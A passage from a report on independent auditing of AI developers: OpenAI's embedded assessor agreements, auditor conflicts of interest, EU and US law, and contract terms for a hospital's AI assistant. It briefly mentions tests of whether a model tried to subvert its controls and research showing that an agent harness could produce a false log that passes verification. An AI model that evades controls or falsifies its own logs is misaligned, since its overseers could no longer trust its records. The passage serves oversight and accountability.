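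thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI may try again to buy its assessor.

Anthropic's arrangement is with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a business partnership that included plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt such models, and a damaging report on Claude could hurt that business. Faculty's staff may well be rigorous, and employee-level access, if Anthropic delivers it, would give them more access than Transluce has. But paying them from a neutral fund wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because it comes from Accenture's other work.

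Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from the companies they audit. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. For the hospital, this means F should not also sell A's model or earn fees from B's cloud business, whoever pays for the audit.

### Critics and the case for confidentiality

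Many AI safety researchers said that OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find what they have overlooked. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts it and whom OpenAI hasn't approved.

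Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's control over the assessment's scope, who worked on it for the assessors and whom they interviewed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, but the assessors' own announcements confirm most of the terms it criticises. The objection about staff is weaker, since any company would screen outsiders before showing them unreleased models. Control over interviewees matters more, because OpenAI could leave out people who know about a problem.

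thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could find that a model never tried to subvert its controls, and nobody outside would know whether OpenAI had followed its own rules in deciding to release it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to cover part of this in their follow-up, which is meant to examine how test results inform release decisions.

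OpenAI replied that embedded assessments don't yet have standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can request statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than Altman promised.

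The companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. They told Reuters that evaluators working inside one laboratory might carry its secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues also note that people who assess several developers may pass on knowledge unintentionally. Publishing the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring before there was a fix would have helped anyone trying to exploit it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication.

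These reasons justify limiting what assessors publish more than limiting what they see. If assessors work in OpenAI's building, on its devices and under confidentiality agreements, they can read a sensitive document without taking it anywhere. Companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers examine secrets on similar terms. Full access to Slack is harder to justify because the messages include personal conversations and customers' information, but assessors could search channels about safety and releases.

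Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. They also want an independent mediator to settle disputes. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, so nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation has the final say.

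The pilot may already have run into problems. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent it from reaching a conclusion. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and its report may partly restate limits that Apollo disclosed in November. Apollo's two reports should resolve this, since Apollo has the right to say which questions it couldn't assess.

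### The dismissed researchers

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and the resulting dispute made these restrictions more contentious. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration.

After the November announcement, the three said its terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had publicly promised employee-like access, and wrote that "Nobody had a good answer".

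Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have had good reason to discipline people for sharing confidential material, and its terms may still give it too much control. An outsider would need to know what the three shared, with whom, and what OpenAI's rules allowed before judging the dismissals.

The dismissals could affect the assessments whether or not they were fair. An approved employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders may answer questions cautiously and volunteer nothing. OpenAI could reduce this problem by stating in writing what employees may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. The hospital's contracts with A, B and E could include the same promise for staff who talk to F.

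### What the law requires in Europe

F could avoid much of this negotiation if the law gave auditors a right to the records. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring high-risk systems to log events automatically. The company that puts the system on the market (the provider) and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

This duty was to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

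The hospital's assistant may not be covered. Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, but probably not ones that look up files and draft letters. If the assistant also began ranking patients in the emergency department, the logging duty would apply.

Even then, the Act would let the hospital and E keep their own logs. It doesn't require a copy with another party, a published hash or any other protection against later changes. E could meet the logging duty with a harness that records its own actions. Dai and colleagues showed that this arrangement could produce a false log that still passed verification.

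The Act reaches other suppliers indirectly, by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its tools, services or components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If E were the provider, it would need such an agreement with A, and probably with B if B's service were part of the product. F could ask E to include signed model identifiers in these agreements, but the Act wouldn't require E to do so, nor would it give F a right to inspect B.

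The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts to do this and fine a developer that refuses access. These powers have applied since August 2026. They are much stronger than anything in the OpenAI agreements because the Commission doesn't need the developer's consent, but F can't use them unless the Commission appoints it.

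| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it reach the chipmaker, cloud host or agent software supplier? | Must another party hold the records? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act's logging duty | Providers and users of high-risk systems | The agent software supplier if it is the provider; others mainly through contracts | No |
| Commission's power to evaluate models | Developers of general-purpose models | Only if they also develop such a model | No |
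| Access terms in the EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | Only if they also develop such a model | No |
| Transluce's agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI and Transluce | No | No |

### American laws and a voluntary accord

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as who in a company may approve a release. It is a poor way to check which model B is serving, because B could switch to a cheaper one for months between audits. An annual audit of A would also not show whether the hospital's harness had logged every email.

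Two California proposals concern the auditors themselves. An early 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to open their records, but they might also look for the most lenient certifier. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. These would help the hospital choose F and report any misconduct by F. Neither proposal would by itself require B to give F access or require anyone to keep a separate log.

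The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It isn't legally enforceable, so a company that backed out of an audit would face only embarrassment and political pressure.

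OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the accord. This shows that a voluntary promise can lead to assessments within two months, but also that the company making it can decide what fulfils it.

Unusually, the accord includes a chipmaker, Nvidia, and a cloud provider, Google. However, its terms concern each company's own controls. They wouldn't require Nvidia to help F verify an attestation, or Google to let F compare a customer's requests with its server logs. Having an outside auditor also doesn't mean that a copy of a company's records is kept outside the company.

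A lawsuit can force a company to produce records that it would not give an assessor it works with voluntarily. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can seek internal messages and decision records that Apollo and Transluce may never see. But they would be examining past events, and could obtain only records that still existed.

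### What the hospital can put in its contracts

None of these laws gives F a general right to inspect B's servers or E's harness, so the hospital has to obtain that access through its contracts. The hospital could ask B for a daily hash of the request log, notice of any change to the model or its precision, and the right to have F re-run samples. It could ask E for notice of changes to the harness and permission for F to test it with invented patients. A would need to publish the hash of the weights it evaluated and let F use a copy, perhaps inside an enclave.

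The hospital buys nothing directly from the chipmakers, C and D, so it would have to reach them through B. B could promise to report any security warning about its chips within a few days and to stop relying on attestations from affected machines. B could also tell F who guards the building and let F visit.

The contracts should also settle what F may publish. F could accept redactions to protect patients and trade secrets, as long as it can list every access request a supplier refused and explain which conclusions the refusals affected. A small hospital may not be able to get these terms from a large cloud company, but a group of hospitals buying together would have a better chance and could share the cost of F's work.
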